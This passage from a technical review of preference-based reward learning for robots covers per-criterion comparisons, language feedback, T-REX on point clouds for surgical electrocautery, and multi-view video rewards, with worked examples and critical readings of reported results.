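A single annotator who applies one sensible rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three attempts all use the spatula. Attempt A takes 20 seconds and leaves the toast 3 cm off the centre of the plate, B takes 30 seconds and leaves it 2 cm off, and C takes 40 seconds and leaves it 1 cm off. The annotator cares most about neat plating but can't see a difference of 1 cm. A therefore beats B, and B beats C, because the plating looks the same and the faster attempt wins. But C beats A, because the 2 cm difference is visible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also explains circular preferences this way, with different attributes deciding different comparisons.

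*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if the log odds of the comparisons add up to zero around every closed loop, such as A over B, B over C, C over A. In the Bradley-Terry model each log odds is a difference of scores, so the sum (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) is zero. If the annotator in the example follows the rule 73% of the time, each log odds is 1 and the loop adds up to 3. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three attempts the same score, so the robot learns nothing about speed or plating from these comparisons.

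Asking about each criterion separately removes this conflict. On speed, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. On plating, the annotator rates A and B as equal, rates B and C as equal, and prefers C to A. Torne and colleagues discard ties, so the only plating label left is C over A, which a score can easily fit.

Another option is to keep the overall question and give the model a way to represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models by adding a second term to the difference of scores. In its simplest form, each answer also gets a direction on a circle, and the extra term is proportional to the sine of the angle from one answer's direction to the other's. Three answers spaced evenly around the circle then beat each other in a loop. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge answers, the gain was small, for example 1.23% for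 a model built on Gemma-2B-it. Such a model could fit the toast labels better, but it wouldn't show a user which criterion produced the cycle or let the user ask for more of that criterion.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that the loop test also can't detect a steady habit, such as favouring whatever looks familiar. The scores then fit the labels but misrepresent what the person would choose after careful thought. Asking separate questions doesn't rule this out either, although a narrow question probably leaves less room for habit.

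### One question per criterion

In Freeform Preference Learning, an annotator watches recordings of two attempts side by side, names a criterion such as "hygiene" or "speed", and marks which attempt is better on it or that they are equivalent. The annotator can then compare the same pair on other criteria. For the toast task, people wrote the criteria themselves. For setting a table, folding shorts and placing a cube in a bowl, the designers fixed the list beforehand, according to the paper's description of the interface. This conflicts with the paper's account of annotators writing their own criteria for the shorts as the folding improved.

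One reward model covers all the criteria of a task. It is a vision-language model, Qwen 3.5 VL with 4 billion parameters, and its input begins with a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?". After the question come images from two cameras, one on the wrist and one beside the robot, at 20 moments spread over the attempt. Torne and colleagues restrict what the network can look at, so that the score for each moment depends on the question and on the images up to that moment, but not on later ones. The attempt's score on criterion c is the sum:

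R(τ | c) = r(o₁ | c) + r(o₁, o₂ | c) + … + r(o₁, …, o₂₀ | c)

Here τ is the attempt and o₁ to o₂₀ are the camera images. Because each term covers all the images so far, the network can give a low hygiene score to toast that lies neatly on the plate if the fingers touched it earlier. A reward model that scores single images, such as Wang and colleagues' model, cannot take the earlier touch into account.

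The loss for a pair is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, added up over the criteria on which the annotator picked a winner. Call the spatula attempt S and the finger attempt F. The annotator prefers S on hygiene and F on handling. In this example, the scores before a training step are:

| Criterion | Score of S | Score of F | Preferred | Model's probability for that answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
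| Hygiene | 1.0 | 0.4 | S | σ(0.6) = 65% | 0.44 |
| Handling | 0.8 | 0.5 | F | σ(−0.3) = 43% | 0.85 |

The total loss is 1.29. Training raises S's hygiene score and lowers F's, with a gradient of magnitude 0.35 on each. It also raises F's handling score and lowers S's, with a gradient of magnitude 0.57 on each. If S comes to lead by 3 on hygiene and F by 3 on handling, the loss falls to 0.10.

If a model had only one overall score, the same two labels would contradict each other. With g as the gap between the two scores, the loss is −log σ(g) − log σ(−g), which has its minimum of about 1.39 at g = 0. Training therefore makes the scores equal, as if the annotator had called a tie, and the information that S is cleaner and F is gentler is lost.

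### Training a policy to follow requested scores

Most methods so far need a single reward to maximise. Torne and colleagues instead keep a separate score for each criterion and include the scores in the policy's text instruction. They start from π0.5, a pretrained policy that takes camera images and text and outputs robot actions, and train it to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad. The text for each attempt lists its scores, such as "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1" for an attempt at a toast task. The policy thus learns what both hygienic and unhygienic attempts look like. When the robot is in use, a person asks for high scores.

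The program standardises each score in the text by subtracting the average score on that criterion over all the recordings and dividing by the standard deviation, so 2.0 on speed means two standard deviations faster than average. This also fixes the constant and the scale that Bradley-Terry scores leave undetermined, because adding 5 to every speed score, or doubling them all, does not change the standardised scores.

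The cycle can repeat, with the policy making new attempts, annotators comparing them, and the team training again. On the shorts, annotators first focused on whether each fold happened at all and later on wrinkles and alignment.

### Four real tasks and two simulated ones

The real tasks ran on a Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The comparisons came from 239 to 325 pairs of recordings per task. For the toast task, 295 pairs yielded more than 1,477 labels, about five per pair, in 41 different wordings that Torne and colleagues group into six topics.

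Freeform Preference Learning compared its method with two kinds of imitation and with two versions that learn one overall score and request it from the policy in the same way. One version used as many pairs as the method. The other used far more pairs, so that its number of labels was closer to the method's number of criterion labels.

| Success rate | Table setting | Toast | Shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
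|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation, with successful robot attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall score, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall score, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 points is the difference between averages of 75% and 37% on the real tasks only. The runner-up, at 37%, is imitation with successful attempts added, which did better than both versions with an overall score. The cube task inflates the gain somewhat, because it tests whether the robot uses the bowl that the user asks for, out of three, and an overall score gives the user no way to specify one. As expected, the policies without criteria placed the cube almost at random. Without that task, the average gain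 is 33 points, which is still large.

The difference is clearest on the toast task, where the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts with 1,492 overall labels and in 14 of 20 with about the same number of criterion labels. On the shorts, it succeeded 6 times with overall labels and 11 times with criteria. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to criteria about 10% of the time. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the vagueness of the word "overall". The contractors who judged the simulated hopper in 2017 had a written rule for settling conflicts, and a similar rule for the toast, such as putting hygiene first, might have made the overall labels more useful.

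Annotators were about 1.85 times faster per label with criteria, because most of the time goes into watching the videos. Five labels on one pair take about 2.7 times as long as a single overall label, but the 1,492 overall labels for the toast took nearly twice as long as the 1,477 criterion labels. For the shorts, the team stopped at 1,336 overall labels because matching the number of criterion labels would have taken too much effort, and those overall labels still took more time than the criterion labels. So less human effort doesn't explain the weak results of the overall score.

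The simulated results are less one-sided. In the first task, the arm has to put a loaf of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 84% of attempts, with a standard error of 9 points over three training runs. A baseline that learned one overall score from the same number of labels succeeded in 79%, with a standard error of 6, so the difference could easily be chance. Another baseline kept the reward model with separate criteria but trained the policy by weighted imitation, in which attempts with a higher average score count for more, and succeeded in only 18%. On this task, most of the benefit came from giving the policy the scores as input, which also works with a single score.

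In the second task, the arm must put a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy trained on two criteria, speed and choice of peg, reached the right-hand peg every time and took 35% less time than the best policy with an overall score. It was faster than any right-peg demonstration, so it had combined the speed of the fast left-peg demonstrations with the target of the right-peg ones. When asked for the left peg instead, it was equally reliable and fast.

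The policies with an overall score also placed the nut on the left peg in 96% to 97% of the reversed trials, though more slowly. This may be because, with two pegs, a low overall score is enough to request the other one. Torne and colleagues present this reversal as something only their method can do with a single policy, but the three-bowl task on the real robot is better evidence that separate criteria allow steering.

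They also plotted the learned rewards over one attempt at setting the table. The criterion scores rose around when the arm placed the matching item, while the overall reward jumped near the end, when nothing in particular had happened. This suggests that criteria help the network find which moments matter, but the plot covers only one attempt, chosen for illustration.

### Saying what should change

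People can also name a criterion without comparing two attempts. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, show a person one attempt and ask how it should change. In their kitchen scene, the person might answer "move farther from the stove". This answer gives the criterion and the direction of change, and the person watches half as much video as they would to compare two attempts.

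The system first has to learn what such phrases mean. Its training data are pairs of attempts with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first, whether or not anyone would prefer it that way. One network turns an attempt τ into a list of numbers φ(τ), and another turns a phrase l into a list ψ(l) of the same length. Training raises this probability for phrases that fit the pair:

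σ( ψ(l) · φ(second) − ψ(l) · φ(first) )

For any fixed phrase, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with ψ(l) · φ(τ) as the attempt's score on that criterion. On held-out data, the dot product of the phrase's vector and the difference between the two attempts' vectors was positive for 84.9% of pairs in one simulator and 82.9% in another.

The second stage learns what a particular person wants. When someone answers an attempt with the phrase l, the system adds the two lists, φ + ψ(l), and treats the result as the attempt the person would have liked to see. Nobody records or runs this attempt. The reward r then learns from two Bradley-Terry terms:

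loss = −log σ( r(φ + ψ(l)) − r(φ) ) − average over other phrases l′ of log σ( r(φ + ψ(l)) − r(φ + ψ(l′)) )

The first term trains the reward to be higher for the improved attempt than for the one shown. The second trains it to be higher for the improved attempt than for the attempts that other phrases would have produced. This assumes that people mention the change that matters most to them. Suppose the reward of the attempt shown is 0, and it would be 1 with more distance from the stove and 1.5 with more speed. After "move farther from the stove", the first term is 0.31 and the second, with speed as the only alternative, is 0.97. Training therefore mostly corrects the higher reward for speed. In simulation, the two terms together worked better than either alone. The assumption behind the second term could fail in practice, for example if people mention whatever is easiest to put into words.

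Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook while keeping away from a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 phrases in one session and 20 ordinary comparisons in another, and half the people started with phrases. Average survey scores were 23.9% higher for phrases, and answers took 11.3% less time, including typing. Nine people found phrases time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight people called comparisons convenient, and six called phrases convenient. Ratings of the robot's best attempt were also higher with phrases over the whole session, and the difference was statistically significant.

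The conditions favoured phrases, though, because the training phrases all described the arm's speed, its distance from the pan or its success with the spoon, and the instructions asked participants to care about exactly these. In the journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that each phrase covers one predefined feature and that the system can't use a remark like "Be careful around that stove". They also add a weight to the second term and a way of choosing which attempt to show. With chosen attempts, survey scores rose another 8.31%, but ratings of the robot's behaviour showed no statistically significant improvement.

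Yang and colleagues combine all of a person's phrases into a single reward, which therefore includes the person's trade-offs between the named criteria. Torne and colleagues leave the trade-offs open until someone tells the robot which scores to aim for.

### Labels, criteria and target scores

Although each label takes less time, Freeform Preference Learning still needs people to compare a few hundred pairs of recordings for every new task, and the robot has to produce those recordings.

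Adding a criterion later also takes a lot of work. The reward model accepts any wording, but the policy's prompt lists a fixed set of criteria, five for the toast and ten for the shorts. If a user also wants the robot to be quiet, somebody has to compare attempts on noise, which the camera images may not show, and the team has to update the reward model, rescore the recordings and retrain the policy.

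The wording of a criterion also has to make clear which direction is better. One toast criterion is "destroying the toast", where a high score presumably means that the toast survived. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem in a study of self-driving cars by phrasing each question so that winning a comparison was always good, such as "less aggressive" or "less collision risk".

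Someone must then choose the target scores, which Torne and colleagues leave to future work. A target of 2.0 on every criterion may describe an attempt that nobody has recorded or that no robot could make. Peg choice and speed combined well because a robot can be fast on either peg. Speed and smoothness of folding are more likely to conflict, and it is hard to predict which will suffer when the policy can't achieve both.

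Bhatia and colleagues show that such a choice can change the result. Fifty people compared five driving policies on five criteria and overall. Their stated weights for the criteria were nearly equal, averaging between 0.18 and 0.22, and the policy that won overall also won under all nine weightings the team tried. The team then set targets instead of weights. In their simplest illustration, a policy must win at least 40% of its comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed against any rival. For each of two such sets of targets, they computed the random mixture of the five policies that came closest to meeting it, using the same comparisons both times. They then asked 41 new people to compare the mixtures with the previous winner. One mixture won, with 66% preferring it, and the other lost, with 71% preferring the previous winner. The win has a p-value of 0.03, but the evidence is weaker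 than that suggests because the team tested two mixtures and needed only one to succeed.

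## A reward learned on point clouds: surgical electrocautery

A reward model can only learn criteria that can be judged from its input. A camera image records the colour of the nearest surface along each line of sight but not its distance, so a ball 1 cm wide at 30 cm from the camera looks the same size as one 2 cm wide at 60 cm. This hardly matters for opening a drawer, but it matters in electrocautery, in which a surgeon cuts tissue with an electrically heated tool, because a tip that seems to touch the tissue in the image may be a centimetre above it. Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) therefore fitted the reward model in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* to 3D points instead of images.

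### What a depth camera adds and leaves out

A depth camera measures a distance for each pixel, and simple geometry converts the pixel's position and distance into a point in space. In a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, for example, a point 30 cm away that appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre lies 30 × 100 / 600 = 5 cm to the right of the camera's axis. If it were 60 cm away, it would lie 10 cm to the right. Doing this for every pixel gives a point cloud, in which the gap between the tool and the tissue can be measured in centimetres.

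A single depth camera captures the scene from one side, so the cloud has no points on the back of an object or on anything the tool covers. This is why Karimi and colleagues call their clouds "partial-view". A second camera can fill in some of the missing points. Their clouds also record only the three coordinates of each point, not its colour, so a reward model fitted to them couldn't learn, for example, to penalise charring the tissue.

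Missing depth information and hidden surfaces cause different errors. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, Liuchen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model still images from recordings of surgical tasks and had it name the furthest stage the robot reached. In simulation, the model had the most trouble naming the exact stage when the robot inserted a small tube called a shunt, because the camera could hardly see the tube slide into place. On videos of a real arm, the hardest task was moving pegs, whose stages look alike from one view. Depth information would probably help with the pegs but not with the tube.

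### Compressing the cloud

Karimi and colleagues worked mainly in simulation, with a surgical robot arm and two tasks. In the Sphere task, two small spheres represent the points where one tissue is attached to another. The tip of the arm has to reach both, in either order, and each sphere disappears when the tip reaches it. In the Cutting task, a sheet of tissue is attached to a flat surface at one random point. A fixed program lifts the sheet, and the tip has to reach the attachment point, which the reward model has to infer from how the lifted sheet deforms. The simulator can't burn tissue, so reaching the point counts as cutting it.

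Learning to read 3D shapes from preference labels alone would take many labels, so the team first trained an autoencoder on unlabeled clouds. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses the input into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that is trained to rebuild the input from that list, so the list has to keep what matters about the shape. Here the input is 256 points, or 768 coordinates, and the list has 256 numbers. For each number, the encoder takes the largest value that any point produced, so the order of the points doesn't matter.

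Training needs a measure of how far the rebuilt cloud is from the original, and the points in the two clouds don't come in matching pairs. The team added up two measures:

- The Chamfer distance takes each point in either cloud, finds the nearest point in the other cloud, and adds up the squared distances.
- The Earth Mover's distance pairs the points of the two clouds one to one, in whichever way makes the total distance smallest, and returns that total.

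Suppose the original cloud has three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 10 mm. One decoder rebuilds them at 0, 10 and 10 mm, and another at 1, 2 and 11 mm.

| Rebuilt cloud | Chamfer distance | Earth Mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 11 | 4 | 3 |

The Chamfer distance is lower for the first decoder because every point has a neighbour within 1 mm in the other cloud. But that decoder moved a third of the points from one end to the other, as if it had drawn one sphere too thin and the other too thick. The Earth Mover's distance penalises this because one point has to travel 9 mm. The second decoder keeps the shape and shifts it by 1 mm. Karimi and colleagues got the best results when the Earth Mover's term started at about a fifth of the Chamfer term.

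They trained the autoencoder on clouds from 71,000 random positions of the two spheres and from 10,000 lifted sheets. They then froze its weights and appended the 3D position of the arm's tip to its 256 output numbers, so the reward model's input is 259 numbers per step. Without the tip's position, the reward in the Sphere task would stay the same until a sphere disappeared, and the robot would get no credit for moving closer to one. The change in the cloud when a sphere disappears is also useful, because the reward model can then give high rewards only near the remaining sphere.

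### T-REX: learning from ranked attempts

The reward model learns from ranked trajectories using Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced the method for demonstrators who aren't very good. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best, and every pair in the ranking becomes a preference label for the usual Bradley-Terry loss on summed rewards. The policy then trains on the learned reward without further labels.

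Methods that infer a reward from unranked demonstrations usually look for one that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. A policy trained on such a reward is unlikely to do much better than the demonstrator. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. A ranking rules out that reward, because under the Bradley-Terry model a zero reward gives each demonstration in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

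The policy can beat the best demonstration. Suppose that in three attempts the tool ends up 30, 20 and 10 mm from the attachment point, and that the ranking puts the 10 mm attempt first. A policy that imitates the best attempt stops at 10 mm. A reward equal to minus the distance fits the ranking and is highest at 0 mm, so a policy trained on it moves the tool to the attachment point, which no demonstration reached. However, a reward that peaks at 10 mm and falls off on both sides fits the ranking equally well, so whether the policy gets closer than 10 mm depends on how the network generalises.

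Brown and colleagues had mixed results with T-REX. Their demonstrations came from policies saved at intervals during training, ranked by true score. On eight Atari games, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. The reported scores are from the best of three training runs, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that nobody clearly won or lost, though the policy still did slightly better than its demonstrations. Of three simulated walking robots, two outran their best demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality, while the four-legged "ant" did worse than its demonstrator at one of two levels. The learned reward followed the true one less closely for the ant than for the other two.

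T-REX can still work when some labels are wrong. On one of the walking robots, it performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations, and used the most common of six answers as the label for each pair. Between 63% and 88% of these labels were right, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

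Collecting all labels at the start had worked badly for Christiano and colleagues because their early clips showed only an untrained robot flailing. T-REX depends on demonstrations that vary widely in quality. Karimi and colleagues produced this range with a program that chose at each step whether to send the tip to an attachment point or to a random place in the workspace, so some trajectories reached the points often and others rarely or never. The reward model's training data therefore included the tip at an attachment point, and the policy only had to learn to go there directly and stay, which is easier than the extrapolation T-REX is known for.

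### How many labels a ranking gives

For the Sphere task, Karimi and colleagues generated 30 random scenes with 30 trajectories each and compared trajectories only within a scene. Ranking the 30 trajectories in a scene gives 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, so the 30 scenes give 13,050. The team drew 14,000 pairs from these with replacement, which covers about 8,600 different pairs on average. The Cutting task had 60 scenes, or 26,100 pairs, and the team again drew 14,000.

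Many pairs in a ranking are redundant. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, the label for A and C adds nothing. Sorting 30 trajectories typically takes at least 108 comparisons, so 30 scenes would need about 3,200 human answers instead of 13,050. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, that is about three to four and a half hours of work, though whole trajectories would probably take longer to judge than short clips.

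No person ranked anything in this study, though. The rankings came from a reward function that the designers wrote and hid from the learner:

R = 1 / (d² + ε)

Here d is the distance from the tip to the nearest attachment point, and ε is a small number that keeps R finite, 0.0001 in the Sphere task. With distances in metres, R is 10,000 at the point, 5,000 at 1 cm and about 99 at 10 cm. One step at the point outweighs 100 steps at 10 cm, so the ranking mostly reflects how much time the tip spent very close to the points. Because the rankings are computed from R, they contain no mistakes. Karimi and colleagues do not examine how well non-experts would rank the attempts or how sensitive the learned reward is to errors, and they leave both questions to future work. They cite studies in which untrained people judged recordings of surgical skill much as experts did. This is encouraging, but those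 studies concern human operators rather than robots.

They also measured how the reward model's accuracy on test pairs changed with fewer labels, drawn this time without replacement:

| Training pairs | Sphere task | Cutting task |
|---|---|---|
| 13,050 | 86.7% | 76.9% |
| 6,525 | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| 3,262 | 85.9% | 79.4% |
| 1,631 | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| 815 | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| 407 | 72.1% | 79.4% |

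For the Sphere task, accuracy drops with fewer than about 3,000 pairs. For the Cutting task, it stays between 76% and 80% across the numbers of pairs tested, so more labels wouldn't have helped. The Cutting errors probably come from the input, since the attachment point shows only in the shape of the lifted sheet, or from pairs whose order depends on a few millimetres. To reach 80% success with the final policy, the team needed 6,525 pairs for the Sphere task and only 815 for the Cutting task.

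A ranking also doesn't show which moments made one attempt better than another, so the network has to infer them. Liuchen and colleagues tried to supply this information by having a vision-language model report the furthest stage the robot reached in each attempt and when it first got there. Averaged over five simulated surgical tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 75.2% of the time, against 35.0% for a baseline that learned from pairwise comparisons of images. That gap overstates the weakness of comparisons, because the stage-and-time method also reused recorded attempts in a better way. Plain ratings from the same vision-language model came within 7.4 points of the stage-and-time method when Liuchen and colleagues used the same learning method for both, but they did not run this control for comparisons.

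### Simulated tissue and beef

Karimi and colleagues trained a policy on the reward learned from rankings, using 450 simulated robots in parallel. It succeeded in about 80% of attempts on both tasks. A policy trained on the hidden true reward did 5 to 10 percentage points better, succeeding in 85% of attempts on the Sphere task and nearly 90% on the Cutting task.

In the paper's headline figures, the policy trained with the learned reward improved on cloning, in which a network copies the demonstrated actions, by 64.13% in the Sphere task and 44.70% in the Cutting task. These are presumably relative gains, which would put the cloned policies at about 49% and 55% success. This was the strongest of the three cloning baselines, because it learned from as many expert demonstrations as T-REX had imperfect ones. But part of the gain comes from practice, which the cloned policies didn't get. Practice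 lets a robot learn to recover from its own mistakes, and training with any reasonable reward would have provided it.

The team then moved the autoencoder, the reward model and the policy to a real robot without retraining them. An arm with an electrocautery tool worked on two attached pieces of beef muscle while a depth camera recorded the scene. From the first point cloud, the policy generated 200 trajectories of 30 steps, and the robot carried out the one with the highest predicted reward without using new observations. When the tool tip settled, the robot switched to a hand-coded left-and-right sweep to cut the tissue.

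Five of seven trials succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could lie anywhere between about 29% and 96%, and no other method was tested on real tissue for comparison. In both failures, the tip stopped just short of the attachment point, and the autoencoder had reconstructed the point cloud poorly. Real tissue probably looked too different from the simulated sheets, so the 256 numbers encoded the wrong shape. A robot could measure the reconstruction error before cutting, because computing the Chamfer distance between a cloud and its reconstruction requires no labels, and this check might have caught both failures.

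The experiments don't show that the reward works from a new viewpoint, which is often the reason for using 3D points. The simulated camera stayed in one place, and the autoencoder learned only from clouds recorded there. If the camera moves, every point's coordinates change unless the program corrects for the camera's new position. Even after that correction, the camera sees a different part of the tissue. Two failures caused by a change in the tissue's appearance suggest that the autoencoder would not handle this well either. The study also has no reward model that uses ordinary images, so it can't show how much the third dimension helped.

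### Point clouds and preferences since 2024

Rewards learned on point clouds have also been used outside surgery. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to pull a sleeve up a person's arm. The state of cloth is hard to describe in a few numbers, so they fitted the reward model to point clouds of the garment and the arm, plus one point for the gripper. The judge, GPT-4o, saw ordinary images of the same moments because it had been trained on images. It compared 4,000 pairs from 485 recorded attempts, many of them imperfect, and the robot learned its policy from those recordings alone.

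On a mannequin's arm, the reward-trained policy and a policy that imitated the same recordings each pulled the sleeve over about 90% of the arm. On a metal robot arm, shaped unlike any arm in the recordings, the reward-trained policy covered 83% and the imitating policy covered 32%, usually because the sleeve got stuck on the forearm. Each figure averages 15 trials with three garments.

A weakness of separating the judge from the reward model is that the judge's mistakes about depth and hidden surfaces go into the labels. From some camera angles, GPT-4o failed to detect that the robot was still holding the garment and judged that the person was already dressed. The reward model learns from that wrong label, even if its own input shows the gripper's position correctly.

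A judge that reads point clouds would avoid this, and *PRISM* (Sun and Chen, 2025) proposed one. The proposed judge turns each point cloud into a list of features and passes the list to a language model with any text about the scene. The model reasons in several steps about what will happen next, then scores each state. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two scores, with an added term that keeps the reasoning close to that of an earlier version of the model. Sun and Chen posted the paper on 13 March 2025. Sun withdrew it on 19 March, citing "critical computational errors invalidating its conclusions" and Chen's withdrawal of consent, so no valid evidence supports the proposal.

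*DeformPAM* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2024) returned to human judges but asked them about actions instead of attempts. Its two-armed robot shaped a pile of nuts into a letter T, laid a rope in a circle and unfolded a crumpled T-shirt. At each step, a policy trained on demonstrations proposed eight actions for the current point cloud. A person marked the best possible action, set aside the proposals too poor to compare, and ranked the rest. If five proposals are worth ranking and three are not, this gives 10 pairs among the five, 15 between the five and the three, and 8 in which the person's own action beats a proposal, 33 in all. The team labelled only 100 to 200 states per task.

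They used the labels to fine-tune a copy of the policy with a loss like GRAPE's. Fine-tuning on so little data made the copy's proposals worse, so the original policy proposes eight actions, and the robot carries out the one that the copy scores highest relative to the original. This worked better than the original policy alone on all three tasks. A separate reward model, fitted to the same labels with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, did well on the T-shirt but fell behind on the nuts and the rope. Chen and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small set of labels. The copy started from a network that had already learned which actions people take, much as the surgical reward model started from an autoencoder that had already learned what lifted tissue looks like.

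Outside robotics, *Sculpting NeRF Geometry* (2026) fits reward models to point clouds and depth maps of computer-generated faces, using a pairwise loss on human preferences. The generator produces the whole 3D shape, so the reward model doesn't have to infer geometry hidden behind a tool.

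## Rankings from several camera views: MVR and Robo-Dopamine

A second depth camera can fill in points that the first one misses, and extra cameras help with ordinary video for the same reason. When a humanoid robot runs, a side camera shows its stride, but the torso hides one arm. A front camera shows both arms but makes the length of a step hard to see.

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) films a simulated robot from four directions, scores the clips with a frozen video-language model, and uses the Bradley-Terry model to carry those scores over to the robot's states. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a comparator that takes several views of each of two moments and estimates how far the robot progressed or regressed between them.

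### From video clips to a score for each state

MVR (multi-view video reward shaping) trains a simulated robot with TQC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and a hand-written task reward. It renders one attempt in nine as a video, using a camera picked at random from four placed at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees around the scene. Each rendered attempt therefore needs one video instead of four.

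A frozen model called ViCLIP, which matches videos with text much as CLIP matches images with text, then compares 64-frame clips with a description such as "a humanoid robot running". Video matters because a single image can't show a gait. An image-based reward is highest for the pose that looks most like running, so the robot can get a high reward by repeatedly returning to that pose.

Using the similarity directly as a reward would require rendering every step of practice, and the humanoid tasks take ten million steps each. Luo and colleagues therefore train a small network f that computes a score from the robot's state, such as its joint angles. Write ψ for the similarity between a clip and the task text. Each pair of clips gets a soft label from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the network makes its own prediction with the same formula:

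μ = σ( ψ(1) − ψ(2) )

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( average of f over clip 1 − average of f over clip 2 )

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy between μ and P. The label is a probability computed from two scores, so no teacher has to compare the clips, and the program can pair any two stored clips, including clips from different cameras.

### A soft label close to one half

Suppose one clip has a similarity of 0.3 to the text and another has 0.2. The soft label is σ(0.1) = 0.525, which is nearly a tie. If the network gives both clips the same score, the slope of the loss is 0.025, compared with 0.5 for a hard label favoring the first clip. The loss is 0.6931 if the network predicts 50% and 0.6919 if it predicts the label exactly, so getting the pair right reduces the loss very little.

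The scale of the similarities determines how far a label is from 50%. Multiplying them by 10 would raise the same pair's label to 73%, and multiplying by 100 would raise it above 99.99%. Luo and colleagues justify the formula by ViCLIP's contrastive training, in which the model learns to match each video with its own caption among many. Models trained this way usually multiply their similarities by a learned factor, often near 100, before converting them to probabilities, but the formula in *MVR* has no such factor. The network's own score is a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, so two clips' scores can't differ by more than 2 and the predicted probability can't exceed 88%.

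Small slopes needn't prevent learning, because common optimisers rescale them. The loss is smallest when the gap between the two state scores equals the gap between the two similarities, so the network learns differences in similarity on the same scale as the similarities. In principle, it could learn the same thing by fitting each raw similarity directly. Luo and colleagues tried that on humanoid tasks and it did worse, which is evidence for comparisons, though they didn't test whether a different scale would do better still.

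A wrong soft label can mislead the network less than a wrong hard one. If the better of two clips scores 0.03 lower, the soft label is 0.4925 and pushes the network only slightly the wrong way, while a hard label would record a clear win for the worse clip.

### The bias of each camera

Errors of that kind are common when there are several cameras, because the similarity depends on the camera as well as the behaviour. Luo and colleagues found that frontal views of the running humanoid often scored higher than others, since more of the body is visible. Suppose a good run scores 0.30 from the front and 0.22 from the side, and a limping run scores 0.25 and 0.17. Changing the behaviour shifts the score by 0.05, while changing the camera shifts it by 0.08.

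| Camera for the good run | Camera for the limp | Gap in similarity | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Front | 0.05 | 0.5125 |
| Side | Side | 0.05 | 0.5125 |
| Front | Side | 0.13 | 0.5325 |
| Side | Front | −0.03 | 0.4925 |

The last pair favours the limp. But the network f reads only the robot's state, which contains no information about the camera, so it can't learn the camera's effect. The best it can do is predict the average, here a gap of 0.05, in which the camera bias cancels. This works if every kind of behaviour appears equally often in front of every camera, which may not be the case with one video per nine attempts and one camera per video.

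Luo and colleagues add a second term to the loss to make better use of the few clips. The network turns each state into a list of 512 numbers, g(s), and the score f(s) is the dot product of that list with one learned list. ViCLIP can also measure how similar two videos are to each other, and the added term is

| ψ(video i, video j) − ḡ(i) · ḡ(j) |

where ḡ is the average of g over a clip. If ViCLIP puts two videos at 0.8, the two averaged lists should have a dot product of 0.8. Every pair of videos thus teaches the network which stretches of behaviour resemble each other, whatever the task text says, and only the final learned list has to come from the soft labels. Without this term, performance was unstable.

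The term can't remove the bias completely, because two videos from the same camera also look more alike than two from different cameras. The network again has to average this out over many pairs.

### The bonus for resembling the best clips

The score f doesn't replace the task reward. At each step the robot receives

r = r(task) + w · average over reference states s′ of log σ( f(s) − f(s′) )

The reference states come from the ten stretches of behaviour with the highest raw similarity to the text so far, pooled over the cameras. This probably favours stretches filmed by cameras that tend to give higher similarity, even though f averages out that advantage. The formula is the Bradley-Terry log probability that the current state beats a reference state, so the bonus is a penalty that shrinks as the robot's states get closer to its own best ones. Whenever f changes, the program recomputes the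 stored rewards, as PEBBLE does.

In Luo and colleagues' formula, the bonus approaches log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 once the robot's behaviour matches the reference set, although they describe it as approaching zero so that the task reward takes over. Where a fall ends the attempt early, this constant penalty slightly weakens the incentive to avoid falling.

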